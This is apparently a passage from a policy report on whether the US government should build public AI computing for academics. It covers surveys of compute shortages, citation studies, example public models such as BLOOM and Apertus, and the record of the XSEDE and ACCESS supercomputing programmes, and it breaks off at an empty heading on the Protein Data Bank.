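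The estimates are optimistic in other ways. Khandelwal and colleagues timed a few training steps on random data and extrapolated from those times, without allowing for crashes or failed attempts. Pythia was also trained on about 300 billion tokens, roughly a seventh of the text assumed for the similar-sized model in the earlier table.

Small machines are still too slow when a team has to repeat a run on different data. Ten runs of the 6.9-billion-parameter model would take more than four and a half years on four A100s and 320 days on eight H100s. With 64 well-connected H100s, they would take about 40 days if speed rose in proportion to the number of chips. A modest cluster would therefore make this kind of research practical without thousands of GPUs.

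### Are people and data scarcer?

Georgetown's CSET surveyed people working on AI in the United States in 2022 and published the results the next year as *The Main Resource is the Human*. *Resource Democratization*, by Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024), presented the survey at an academic conference. The survey received 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones. Of those who completed it, 274 worked in academia and 120 in industry.

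Ninety percent of respondents said that specialised knowledge or skills had been very or extremely important to their most significant recent project, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data. If their budget doubled, about half would hire people first, and only about a fifth would buy compute first. They also reported rejecting or abandoning projects more often for lack of data or researchers than for lack of compute. In the previous two years, 43% had never rejected a project because of insufficient compute, although 76% had at least sometimes revised one for that reason.

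Academics reported spending less than industry researchers on their most compute-intensive projects, but the two groups' GPU-hours did not differ significantly. They may still have had unequal computing power, because an hour on an old chip counts the same as an hour on a new one. According to the specifications Khandelwal and colleagues listed, an A100 does more than four times as many operations a second as the gaming GPU that many academics use. Academics were also more likely to say that their computing needs had grown faster than their access.

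Concern was greatest among academics who already used a lot of compute, which fits the view that only a minority of researchers have a serious shortage. Gelles and colleagues warned that offering more compute to everyone could widen the gap between heavy users and other researchers, because heavy users would be the most eager to claim it.

The survey has several weaknesses. CSET had contact details for about 31,000 people, and fewer than 2% of them responded. Most of the list came from papers at leading venues, so it missed people who had failed to publish there for lack of equipment. Respondents may also have adapted to the equipment they had. One wrote of "intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked" by shortages. CSET's *Compute Survey 2022* includes the questionnaire and analysis code, but research ethics rules prevented the release of individual responses, so outsiders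 can't test other explanations.

The survey's biggest problem is its age, as it was conducted a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Musser, who led the original CSET report, argued in The Hill that policy should suit the whole field and not just "a few important but anomalous language models", but those models no longer look so anomalous. According to Hao and colleagues, foundation models were the subject of 2% of accepted papers at leading AI conferences in 2022 and 35% in 2024. CSET also said that growth in the largest models' computing needs was slowing, whereas Allen and Taufer reported that the compute used to train notable models was doubling about every five months.

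A shortage of compute can also contribute to a shortage of talent if people leave universities to get better machines. In the CSET survey, heavier users of compute were more likely to call it an important factor in leaving academia. When Gelles and colleagues asked what the government should provide, respondents could pick more than one option; 325 chose grants, 268 chose compute, 238 chose data and 148 chose technical staff. Many people who ranked talent first still wanted public computing, though they preferred money they could spend as they liked.

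More recent reports describe shortages of both. In *Developing Strategies to Increase Capacity in AI Education* (2025), educators complained that students had to compete with researchers for GPUs. They also said companies hired away skilled IT staff, leaving some departments to rely on "one person". *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)* (2025) suggested that an expanded NAIRR could employ research software engineers, who write and maintain programs for scientists. Allen and Taufer wrote that staff at poorer universities often lack time too, because they have heavy teaching loads and little help with grant applications.

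### Do more GPUs lead to better research?

Hao and colleagues found that papers from institutions with more computing power tended to have more citations. The relationship was weak for the number of GPUs and stronger for their combined speed. They also compared accepted and rejected papers at ICLR, the only one of the eight conferences they studied that publishes its rejections. Accepted papers used more GPUs on average, but the distributions of GPU use in the two groups were very similar.

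Their data had large gaps, since only about 17% of papers gave the number of GPUs. The researchers also surveyed 229 first authors. Among the papers with both a published GPU count and one from the survey, 46% reported fewer GPUs than had been used.

Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, studied 13,921 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at three leading language technology conferences. They measured each paper's computing power by multiplying the number of GPUs in its largest reported setup by the speed of each chip. In each year from 2020 to 2023, the top fifth of papers by this measure had at least 84% of the reported computing power but no more than 32% of the citations.

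Chen and colleagues found that papers using ten times as much computing power ranked 3.5 percentile points higher in citations, after adjusting for topic, year, conference and team size. Computing power explained only 0.4% of the variation between papers beyond what those factors explained. On a broader measure that compares papers across a whole field, the difference was 1.3 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

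None of this shows that giving academics more compute would make their work more valuable, for several reasons:

- Well-known researchers attract both equipment and citations. When Chen and colleagues adjusted for the authors' and institutions' earlier records, the estimated effect fell from 3.1 to 2.7 points. They could not adjust for talent or ambition that earlier records don't capture.
- Success can bring in compute. A team whose last paper was widely cited is more likely to win the grant that pays for its next GPUs.
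- Fashionable topics may need more GPUs and also attract more readers. A broad topic label removes only part of this effect.
- Citation percentiles compare papers with one another. If every team had ten times as much compute, the average percentile would still be 50, however much the science had improved.
- Citations are a poor measure of public benefit. A careful check of a company's safety claims could be very useful and attract few citations.

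The weak correlation doesn't show that compute hardly matters. The studies count citations only for finished projects, so they miss experiments that teams abandoned for lack of GPUs. They also include few very large academic runs, so they can't show what universities would do with 1,000 GPUs each.

None of these studies used either of two better tests. One would compare applicants who narrowly won a large computing allocation with those who narrowly missed out, and follow their work for several years. In the other, a funding agency would hold a lottery among proposals that reviewers rated equally.

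### Who would go without under each design

Most projects use fewer than ten GPUs. Of the 2025 papers for which Chen and colleagues had a GPU count, 36% used one or two, 52% used three to eight and 12% used nine or more. Hao and colleagues found a median of four GPUs for accepted papers but an average of 46, because a few projects used far more. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (2025) found a similar pattern on Perlmutter, a DOE supercomputer that serves researchers nationwide. There, 85% of GPU jobs ran on a single four-GPU server, while large jobs took a disproportionate share of the machine.

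Researchers may use less computing power than they want. Sheinberg, Gupta and Li (2026), in *Plenty of Room in the Middle*, monitored a university cluster of 319 GPUs for ten days in autumn 2024 and found that 95% of jobs requested just one GPU. The median wait was about two hours for those jobs and two days for jobs that needed several GPUs. Sheinberg and colleagues suspected that the delay discouraged larger requests. Some researchers can't make such requests, since 41% of the academics who answered Khandelwal and colleagues' survey had no way to run one job across several servers.

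Not all of this demand is for AI research, either. Chemists and chemical engineers reserved 61% of the GPU time on the cluster that Sheinberg and colleagues studied, and computer scientists only 5%.

The cloud's design affects which teams get served. As a simplified example, suppose 1,000 teams share 4,000 GPUs, and each team needs its GPUs for three months of the year. The 900 small teams want eight GPUs each, another 90 teams want 64 each, and the remaining ten want 1,000 each. Together they want about 44% more GPU time than is available.

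| Design | Small teams served (of 900) | Medium teams served (of 90) | Large teams served (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One machine, largest projects first | 30 | 90 | 10 |
| One machine, smallest projects first | 900 | 90 | 3 |
| One machine, 30% reserved for large projects, then smallest first | 900 | 62 | 4 |
| 62 separate clusters of 64 GPUs | 900 | 90 | 0 |
| 500 separate servers of eight GPUs | 900 | 0 | 0 |

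The managers could leave 870 teams without time on the large machine or only seven, depending on whom they served first. The third row uses the share that Anthropic proposed for a handful of very large projects. The separate servers would meet every small request but be idle more than half the time, because nobody could combine them for bigger jobs. The 64-GPU clusters would serve all but ten teams and would suit the repeated training experiments described earlier, which are too big for one server but don't need a giant machine.

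However, a count of teams favours small projects because it leaves out everyone who might use an open model that a large team releases. The citation studies cannot show how valuable such models would be.

Better software could also ease the shortage. On the cluster that Sheinberg and colleagues monitored, people waited for days while only 29% of the GPU processing capacity was in use on average. The scheduler gave each job whole GPUs, even though half the jobs used less than 5% of their GPUs' capacity. *Extracting Practical, Actionable Energy Insights from Supercomputer Telemetry and Logs* (2025) found that about three-quarters of jobs on Argonne's Polaris supercomputer used their GPUs for at most half their running time.

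Letting several small jobs share a GPU would shorten the queue and leave more whole GPUs for large jobs. But one job can slow another down or run out of memory and disrupt it, so universities would need skilled staff to make sharing work, and they struggle to keep such staff.

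## What a large public AI supercomputer can and cannot do

Researchers who want to train large models from scratch have the strongest case for a big public machine. Sharing existing GPUs better would do little for them, because they need hundreds or thousands of connected chips at once. Whether the government should buy such a machine depends on how close it could come to the machines companies use, and on how much researchers can achieve with less computing power than those companies have.

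### How close public money can get

In January 2019 the world's leading AI supercomputer was Summit, the DOE machine whose costs Stanford HAI used in its blueprint. By March 2025 it was Colossus, a 200,000-GPU machine that Elon Musk's company xAI had built in Memphis. Its hardware cost an estimated $7 billion, and it had more than 50 times Summit's performance.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) tracks ownership in a dataset of about 500 machines. Companies owned less than 40% of the computing power in 2019 and about 80% in 2025, while the share of governments and universities fell from about 60% to 15%. The dataset covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and the true private share is probably higher because companies disclose less about their machines than governments do.

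The performance of the leading public machines rose 1.9-fold a year, compared with 2.7-fold for company-owned ones. The largest public machine in the dataset, DOE's El Capitan, had 22% of Colossus's performance and is used mainly for nuclear weapons work.

The gap has widened since. Epoch AI compares data centres in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would have the same peak performance. The record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and was 200,000 H100-equivalents in February 2025. This trend implies a record of about 1.6 million by November 2026. El Capitan would be about 44,000, less than 3% of that.

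Epoch AI's *The largest AI data centers by power capacity* (2026) ranked Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, first in November. Anthropic uses the site, which can draw about 1,037 megawatts, more than the average demand of San Diego. Another Epoch AI page ranks Colossus 2 first, at 1,246 megawatts. The website Tech Jack Solutions, citing Epoch AI, put the cost of New Carlisle at $35 billion.

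European governments have built some of the largest public machines for open research:

| Machine | Owner | Size | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 megawatts | $35 billion |
| Colossus (March 2025) | xAI | 200,000 GPUs | $7 billion for hardware |
| JUPITER, Germany | EU and German governments | 24,000 GPUs | €500 million, including operation |
| Isambard-AI, Britain | University of Bristol, with government money | 5,448 GPUs | £225 million |

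The costs cover different things, but the differences in scale are too big for that to matter. New Carlisle cost about 13 times as much as the US task force wanted for the whole national resource over six years. Liang (2026) reported in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that the 60 or so largest AI data centres in operation or under construction had the combined computing power of about 12 million H100s. Isambard-AI would add less than 0.05% to that.

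Keeping up with the leading machines would require spending more each year. Pilz and colleagues found that their hardware cost rose 1.9-fold a year. At that rate, if the US government spent $430 million on hardware in the first year, the task force's average annual budget, it would have to spend $5.6 billion in the fifth year to buy the same fraction of a leading machine.

### What a run of 10²⁶ operations would take

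The largest data centres are a misleading guide to the computing power needed to train a model, because companies also use them to answer customers' questions and run many experiments. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote on 4 December that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

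That ceiling is within reach of a large public machine, at least on paper. At the rate assumed earlier, 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per GPU, 10²⁶ operations take 2.5 × 10¹¹ GPU-seconds, or about 69 million GPU-hours:

| Number of GPUs | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.9 years |
| 5,448 (Isambard-AI) | 1.5 years |
| 10,000 | 290 days |
| 24,000 (JUPITER) | 4 months |
| 200,000 (Colossus) | 2 weeks |

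*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, quoted Anthropic's statement that in many cases its Claude models "used considerably less", and noted that the figure included the later stages of training. Anthropic told Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to a note by Mollick that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted. If that means $30 million at $2 per GPU-hour, the model took 15 million GPU-hours, which a 10,000-GPU machine could provide in about two months.

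Another LessWrong user, Vladimir_Nesov, replied that "most" does not rule out Anthropic's largest models having exceeded the ceiling.

The table's figures also hold only if nothing else runs on the machine. The operators of a 10,000-GPU machine would have to turn away every other researcher for most of a year, and the run would have to work the first time.

Hardware failures alone make that unlikely. BLOOM, an academic language model, was trained on 384 GPUs in 2022, and one or two of them failed each week. At the same rate, a 10,000-GPU run would have about four to seven failures a day. Each failure can stop the whole job until engineers replace the faulty server and restart from the last saved copy of the model.

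Companies also need computing for the experiments that come before the main run. According to Pilz and colleagues, the largest company machines between 2019 and 2025 consistently had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs required. A public operator that kept the same margin would use 1,000 of 10,000 GPUs for the main run. Those 1,000 GPUs could do 3 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, about 3% of the ceiling.

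The formula also leaves out data and staff. Somebody has to collect and filter trillions of words before the run begins, and other people have to keep the machine working until it ends.

Knowledge of how the leading companies train their models is the hardest thing to buy. Anthropic let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examine how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR published its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence behind them, saying it wanted to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A university team with as many GPUs as Anthropic would presumably still lack that information.

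A public team could exactly match Anthropic's pretraining, the first stage of training, and still end up with a much weaker model. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports Anthropic's own figures for Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet. The three models had nearly the same pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after that first stage, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of overall ability. Most of the improvement therefore came from later training, especially reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and developers reward good results.

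Anthropic may also be unusually efficient. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, says co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company believed it trained models more efficiently than its competitors, though it could not see their figures. If so, other companies would need more than 10²⁶ operations for similar results, and academics who know less than those companies would need more still.

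### How better methods affect a fixed machine

Training methods improve quickly, so the same result needs less computing every year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability, and related it to computing like this:

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

*C* is a model's capability and *F* is the number of operations used to train it. The value of *k* measures how much capability rises with more computing, and *b* measures how good the methods are. If *b* rises, developers can reach the same capability with fewer operations.

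To separate the two effects, Ho and colleagues looked at groups of models that Meta had trained in the same way at different sizes. Any difference within a group should come from computing alone. This gave an average *k* of 0.168. Among the leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The computing needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of about six each year (e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168)).

The estimate is very uncertain because it rests on three groups of four models. The three groups gave central estimates of four, five and 20, and the full range runs from one (no improvement) to 50. For a 10,000-GPU machine, the difference is enormous:

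| Yearly fall in the computing needed | First year | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 290 days | 290 days | 290 days |
| Sixfold | 290 days | 48 days | 8 days |
| Fiftyfold | 290 days | 6 days | 3 hours |

At the central estimate, a public team that waits two years could reproduce a 10²⁶-operation result in about a week. Academics could then study the result by repeating the run on different data. This is the best argument for a machine that cannot keep up with industry, and it holds even if the government buys no more chips.

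But the team would need to know the newer methods. If companies keep them secret and academics are a year behind, academics need six times as much computing as companies for the same result. A 10,000-GPU machine would then take nearly five years to match a model that a company trained with 10²⁶ operations.

A permanent one-year delay in methods would keep the disadvantage at sixfold, but the disadvantage from a machine that is never upgraded grows over time. Pilz and colleagues quote an estimate that the computing used in the largest training runs rose 4.2-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. Had that continued, a machine that could match the largest run when it opened would be about 18 times too small two years later, or about 106 times too small with the delay in methods included. McCandlish said that much of the recent progress had come from better methods, so this estimate may now overstate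 the disadvantage from hardware and understate the disadvantage from methods.

Published methods have improved more slowly. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better model designs and training techniques cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the combined reduction is about 44-fold over six years, or slightly less than twofold a year. At that rate, the 290-day run would still take about 80 days two years later.

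The study's largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, which would take a single H100 about seven hours. Investigating whether to invest in data or in model design, a question that matters a great deal to the largest companies, therefore took almost no computing. The finding is also a reason not to spend a whole budget on chips, because a public team with poor data would waste much of its machine's capacity.

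The result may not hold for large models, though. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods help little, or even do harm, in small runs but become more useful in large ones. In his invented example, a method saves 10% at 10²⁰ operations and makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A researcher with one server would probably abandon it. Only someone with a large machine could discover its value, and most people with that access now work for companies.

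### What public machines have trained

Public machines have already trained several large language models. BLOOM, Apertus and Olmo 3 show what different sums can buy:

| Model | Machine | GPUs | Operations | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM (2022), 176 billion parameters | Jean Zay, France | 384 A100s | 3.9 × 10²³ | 1.08 million |
| Apertus (2025), 70 billion parameters | Alps, Switzerland | Up to 4,096 GH200s | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | About 4.4 million |
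| Olmo 3 (2025), 32 billion parameters | Ai2's own computers | Up to 1,024 H100s | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | About 0.7 million |

The operations come from the formula explained earlier. The GPU-hours for BLOOM are the actual total. The GPU-hours for the other two assume the H100 rate used throughout and exclude failed runs, so the real totals are probably higher.

More than 1,000 volunteers worked on the language model BLOOM through BigScience, a research collaboration that the company Hugging Face organised. France gave them a computing grant worth about €3 million. The main training run took three and a half months and produced a model slightly larger than GPT-3 that could write in 46 languages. BigScience let anyone download it, subject to some restrictions on use.

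BLOOM's training run began on 11 March 2022, eighteen days before researchers at Google's DeepMind published evidence that developers were building models too large and training them on too little text. They recommended about 20 tokens per parameter, and BLOOM had about two. By their rule, BigScience could have used the same computing to train a better model with 57 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens.

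A company could have applied the lesson to its next model a few months later, but BigScience had only one grant for a training run of this size. In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a family of much smaller models trained on far more text, and researchers soon built more on LLaMA than on BLOOM. BLOOM was still useful for work that closed models did not allow. For example, a team led by Sasha Luccioni of Hugging Face, who took part in BigScience, published a detailed estimate of the carbon emissions from training BLOOM.

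**Apertus.** Three years later, two Swiss technical universities and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre used about 16 times as much computing as BigScience. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes two models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages. The report names about 100 people, 17 of them in the core team. The developers released the models, training code, intermediate versions and scripts for rebuilding the data.

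The team wanted to show that developers could build a large model while respecting the wishes of people who publish on the web. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell automated programs to stay away. The team checked these files in January 2025 and also removed pages that earlier crawls had collected before the owners objected.

The Swiss team also changed the training to keep the model from memorizing text. Training normally corrects the model's guess at every token. The team skipped this correction for some tokens, so the model never learned whole passages word for word. It did not reproduce verbatim even text that appeared 128 times in the training data, and it still did well on ordinary tests. Researchers could not have run this experiment by querying a finished model.

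Apertus was one of the best fully open models for multilingual work, and the telecoms company Swisscom offered it to business customers from the start. But it was well behind the leading commercial models. Its training used about 6% of Kaplan's ceiling of 10²⁶ operations. Fourteen months earlier, Meta had released a model with the same number of parameters, trained on about as much text.

Small experiments mattered as much as the main run. Hernández-Cano and colleagues tested their design on models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters and found that it made training 30% to 40% more efficient. A test with 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens would take about 400 GPU-hours, so a team could run 100 such tests using 1% of the computing in the main run. Dividing a machine between large and small jobs can therefore help a single project as well as many projects.

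Running the machine was itself a research project. In *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps*, Coles, Schuppli and colleagues (2026) describe slow storage and unstable network connections that engineers had to fix before a long training run could work. The supercomputing centre needed help from engineers at Nvidia and at HPE, which built Alps. A government that buys a similar machine without funding the staff to run it could easily end up with a computer that cannot finish a large training run.

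**Olmo and the Ai2 award.** The $152 million award to Ai2, a private non-profit, takes a different approach by giving control of the money to one team with partners at four universities. NSF is providing $75 million and Nvidia $77 million. Ai2 does not have to compete for time on someone else's machine, and it can apply what it learns from one model to the next, which BigScience could not do.

Ai2 released Olmo 3 before the new machines came into use in May 2026, so the model is evidence of the team's ability, not of the award's results. At the $40,000 per GPU worked out earlier, the entire award would buy at most 3,800 H100s, well short of the 10,000 that the ATOM Project proposed for a leading laboratory.

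Other researchers use what Ai2 releases. The Swiss team repeated part of the training of OLMo 2, an earlier model, to check that its own improvements worked on somebody else's design. Patel and Han evaluated their small models with OLMES, a set of tests from Ai2. Both groups benefited from Ai2's large training projects without receiving any of its computing time.

Britain's Isambard-AI opened fully in July 2025 and could in principle provide 48 million GPU-hours a year, enough to train the larger Apertus model about ten times. Its early projects had more varied aims. A University of Liverpool team searched through millions of chemical combinations for new industrial materials, and researchers at University College London worked on detecting prostate cancer in scans.

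Researchers from University College London and Bangor University worked with Nvidia on a model that could reason in Welsh. They started from one of Nvidia's open models and used Isambard-AI to translate training examples and adapt the model. Adapting a model takes much less computing than training a new one, and it was probably the better choice for a language with so little written text. The project needed a good open model and a moderate amount of computing, but it did not need the largest machine in the country.

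### How Britain and the EU divide the time

In Britain, researchers can submit a short application for a brief or exploratory project on Isambard-AI or on Dawn, a smaller machine in Cambridge, while larger projects compete in separate calls. This resembles Stanford HAI's two tiers, except that nobody automatically receives a basic amount.

The EU has a more detailed system for companies. By October 2025 it had chosen 19 sites for AI Factories, which combine supercomputers with technical support, data and training, mainly for start-ups and other small firms. The companies apply in one of three categories:

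| Type of access | Computing time |
|---|---|
| Playground | Up to 5,000 GPU-hours |
| Fast Lane | Up to 50,000 GPU-hours |
| Large Scale | More than 50,000 GPU-hours |

Applicants for the first two categories get an answer within days. Researchers apply through a different channel.

The EU's "large" projects can be small by the standards of AI training. The category starts just below the 58,000 GPU-hours needed to train the 7-billion-parameter model in the earlier table, or about 1% of what was needed for Apertus. Unless managers reserve time for a few much larger projects, a busy supercomputer could fill up with work that would run equally well on several smaller machines.

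The EU has sometimes made such reservations. In a 2024 competition, it split 8 million GPU-hours on the LUMI and Leonardo supercomputers equally among four start-ups. Each received enough time to train a substantial language model, though the chips were slower than H100s.

A public supercomputer can host a very large training run and still leave most of the year's computing for other users. Training Apertus used up to 38% of Alps's 10,752 GPUs. At full speed, the run would have lasted about 45 days, and its 4.4 million GPU-hours were less than 5% of what Alps can provide in a year.

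### What 10,000 GPUs could do in a year

A 10,000-GPU public machine that is busy 80% of the time provides about 70 million GPU-hours a year. Its managers could spend them on any one of these:

- one run of 10²⁶ operations;
- 16 runs the size of the larger Apertus model;
- 1,200 runs of the 7-billion-parameter model.

They could also combine them. Reserving 30% for very large projects, as Anthropic proposed in 2021, would set aside 21 million GPU-hours. That would be enough for four runs the size of Apertus, or two if experiments and failed attempts took as much computing as the runs themselves. The other 49 million GPU-hours would be enough for 840 runs of the smaller model.

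With such a machine, American academics could run the retraining experiments described earlier on much larger models. They could test whether a method that works in a small model still works in one 70 times as large, and publish the result even if it fails. They could also build models for languages and sciences that companies neglect. Some graduate students would learn to run a large training job without first joining a company.

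Academics still could not build a model that competes with the best commercial ones, except perhaps briefly and by giving up nearly everything else. They also could not confirm a company's claims about its own training without access to its model and records, because a model they trained on different data with different methods might behave differently.

Much important safety research does not need such a machine. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, had worked out how to attack six versions of the Firefox browser in a controlled test, at a cost of about $1,000 per attack. A university could pay for a similar study from an ordinary grant. The ability found in that test was more dangerous than any that a model like Apertus is likely to have.

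A large machine is also most useful for large training runs when it is new. Suppose it opens with a tenth of the computing power of the largest company site. If the largest site's computing power keeps doubling every seven months, the machine will have less than 1% as much after 28 months, but its chips will still work well for small projects. The managers could therefore reserve a large share of the machine for big training runs in the first two years, then open most of it to everyone else.

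## What broader research infrastructure has and has not produced

American researchers have shared publicly funded supercomputers since the 1980s, and biologists have shared protein data since the 1970s. Both arrangements have produced important results, but the evidence of how many people used them is much stronger than the evidence of what those people achieved. People who ran the programmes collected a lot of this evidence.

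### One application, many machines

XSEDE, the shared service that Bradley and colleagues wanted NAIRR to copy, allocated computing time and provided training and technical help from 2011 to 2022. NSF spent $257 million on the organisation, not counting the machines, according to *Use of accounting concepts to study research* (Stewart, Costa and colleagues, 2023). In the year to August 2021, more than 11,000 people logged in to its 15 supercomputers and clusters or its one cloud system. Requests for computing time were several times the supply.

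ACCESS replaced XSEDE in September 2022 and made small requests easier. It lets graduate students lead projects and requires only an abstract for smaller ones. ACCESS's *Project Types* lists four award sizes, from Explore, for trying out a machine or teaching a small class, to Maximize, for large-scale research. According to ACCESS's *Impact*, the programme had given 58,952 people access to an allocation and served 2,082 institutions and 208 fields of science by June 2026. Just over 4,000 people run jobs in a typical month.

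Those totals don't show how unevenly people use the machines. *A Workload Analysis of NSF's Innovative HPC Resources Using XDMoD* (Simakov, White and colleagues, 2018) examined 13,226 XSEDE allocations. *Overview of ACCESS allocated cyberinfrastructure usage* (White, DeLeon and colleagues, 2024) covered the first 16 months of ACCESS and the previous decade.

| Group | Share of computing |
|---|---|
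| Largest 1% of allocations, 2011–2016 | 36% of hours awarded |
| Smallest quarter of allocations, 2011–2016 | 0.6% of hours awarded |
| Most active 10% of ACCESS users, 2022–2023 | About 90% of use |
| Most active 10% of principal investigators, 2022–2023 | Just under 80% of use |
| Users at universities with the highest research activity, 2014–2023 | 77% of use |

Foster and colleagues argued that American leadership required much more than "big computations by a few". Yet even on ACCESS, about 1,150 people did 90% of the computing, so a programme can give many people accounts while a few use most of the computing time.

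A science gateway is a website that runs one kind of analysis on a supercomputer, so its users need no account or programming skills. Between September 2022 and December 2023, 25 gateways served 35,185 people, three times as many as used the machines directly, and used 3% of the computing. About half of these people used I-TASSER, which predicts the shapes of proteins. These totals are approximate, because some gateways did not report their users and some people used more than one. On average, a gateway user needed about 1% as much computing as a direct user. Gateways are close to what Foster and colleagues wanted from cloud services.

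It is less clear whether the machines have attracted new research groups. Simakov and colleagues found that the number of principal investigators rose by 40% in XSEDE's first six years. But White and colleagues found that the number of principal investigators whose groups ran jobs did not grow between 2014 and 2023. The groups got bigger, mainly because more graduate students were using the machines. ACCESS reports twice as many projects and principal investigators as there were under XSEDE. Either the growth came after 2023 or the total includes people who have an allocation but have not used it.

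### What the shared machines were worth

Researchers paid XSEDE nothing, so it had no income from which to calculate a return. Stewart and colleagues used a substitute:

return = market value of the services ÷ cost of providing them

For 2014 to 2021, the researchers estimated 1.87 with cautious prices and 3.24 with prices they thought more realistic. Some of the cautious prices were very low. For instance, they valued supercomputing training at the price of a Microsoft Excel course.

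Half of the cautious total depends on a survey that asked the machines' operators how many staff they would have needed to do XSEDE's work themselves. Another 14% comes from one project, the gravitational-wave observatory LIGO. In 2013 its leaders estimated that they needed $75 million of extra hardware to analyse their data. NSF would not pay and sent them to XSEDE, whose staff helped make LIGO's software efficient enough to do without the hardware. Stewart and colleagues credited XSEDE with half the saving. Without LIGO, the return falls from 1.87 to 1.61.

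A return above 1 means that NSF would have paid more to buy the same services elsewhere, but it does not show that the services were worth buying. The researchers had a stake in the result, since several of them worked on XSEDE, and Indiana University, which ran the study, received XSEDE funding for it starting in 2019. They did publish their data so that others could check the result.

Snapp-Childs, Hart and colleagues (2024) tried to value the research itself in *Evaluating Return on Investment for Cyberinfrastructure*. Between 2016 and 2022, the federal government spent about $308 million on XSEDE and the main machines. The study valued everything they had helped produce at $3.7 billion on the most conservative count and more than $22.7 billion on the most generous. Others had also contributed to most of that work, so the team calculated what share of the value XSEDE would need to be credited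 with to cover its cost, which was about 7% on the conservative count.

Of the $3.7 billion in estimated benefits, $2.6 billion is research grants that XSEDE's users won. A grant is income for the researcher but a cost to the funder, often the same government that pays for XSEDE. Another $1 billion is an estimate of environmental benefits. The remaining benefits total about $92 million, less than a third of XSEDE's cost. However, that total values each scientific paper at $1,475, a typical publishing fee, which is a poor measure of what the science is worth.

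The generous count, by contrast, overstates XSEDE's benefits. It includes a fall in average tornado deaths from 84 a year to 45 as a result of XSEDE's weather research. Better forecasts probably helped, but tornado deaths vary greatly from year to year and also depend on whether people receive a warning and have somewhere to shelter.

The best evidence on what extra computing does comes from *Innovation Under Resource Constraints* (Boudou and McKeon, 2024), which used XSEDE's allocation process to study 711 projects. A committee first decided how much time each project needed, ignoring shortages. XSEDE then used a formula to cut the awards to fit the supply, and the size of the cut depended on demand that quarter. Projects with similar needs therefore got different amounts of time for reasons that had little to do with their quality.

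A 10% increase in computing time led to 15% more papers. Researchers with more time also took up newer and less popular topics. Their papers appeared in equally good journals but had fewer citations. This supports the earlier suspicion that citations are a poor guide to what computing contributes. It also raises doubts about an older finding that XSEDE papers were cited more than similar ones. Snapp-Childs, Hancock and colleagues (2025) acknowledged in *Assessing the value of advanced computing infrastructure for supporting research* that the older study's data and analysis are hard to check.

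### Do support staff widen access?

LIGO is a good argument for hiring people who can improve other researchers' software. XSEDE had the equivalent of 92 full-time staff and cost about $20 million a year, so the $75 million LIGO avoided spending would have paid for all of them for nearly four years. But few projects can save that much.

The Campus Champions programme, which began in 2008, tries to bring in researchers who would not otherwise use a supercomputer. Champions are staff, faculty or students who help colleagues at their own institution find suitable machines, apply for time and get started. They may matter most at small colleges, which rarely have separate facilities for research computing, according to *Expanding the Reach of Research Computing* (2022). *Strategies for Democratization of Supercomputing* (2021) reported that there were more than 700 champions at over 300 institutions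 by 2021.

In *Campus Champions*, Brazil, Brunson and colleagues report a 2018 survey of champions in which 80% of respondents said the programme had helped their professional development, but only 35% thought it had had a lot of impact on their campus. Fewer than half of the champions responded, and the survey did not include the researchers they were supposed to help. Two-thirds of respondents worked at institutions that award doctorates, which suggests that many champions were not at the colleges with the fewest resources.

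XSEDE gave champions their own allocations so that colleagues could try a machine before applying. Simakov et al. found that 77% of these allocations were never used, and that champions and their colleagues used only 9% of the hours. Use was low partly because the awards were open-ended, and even a successful trial needs little computing time. A better test would follow colleges before and after they recruited a champion and compare them with similar colleges that had none.

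Universities' own computing centres also provide some evidence. Preston Smith, who works at Purdue's computing centre, treated a university like a factory, with computers as its capital and support staff as its labour. Snapp-Childs and colleagues, including Smith, report that investment in computers and support staff is strongly linked to the number of new PhDs and total research spending. But a rich university can afford more computers, more staff and more doctoral students, so these links would probably appear even if the computing made no difference.

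### The Protein Data Bank and AlphaFold

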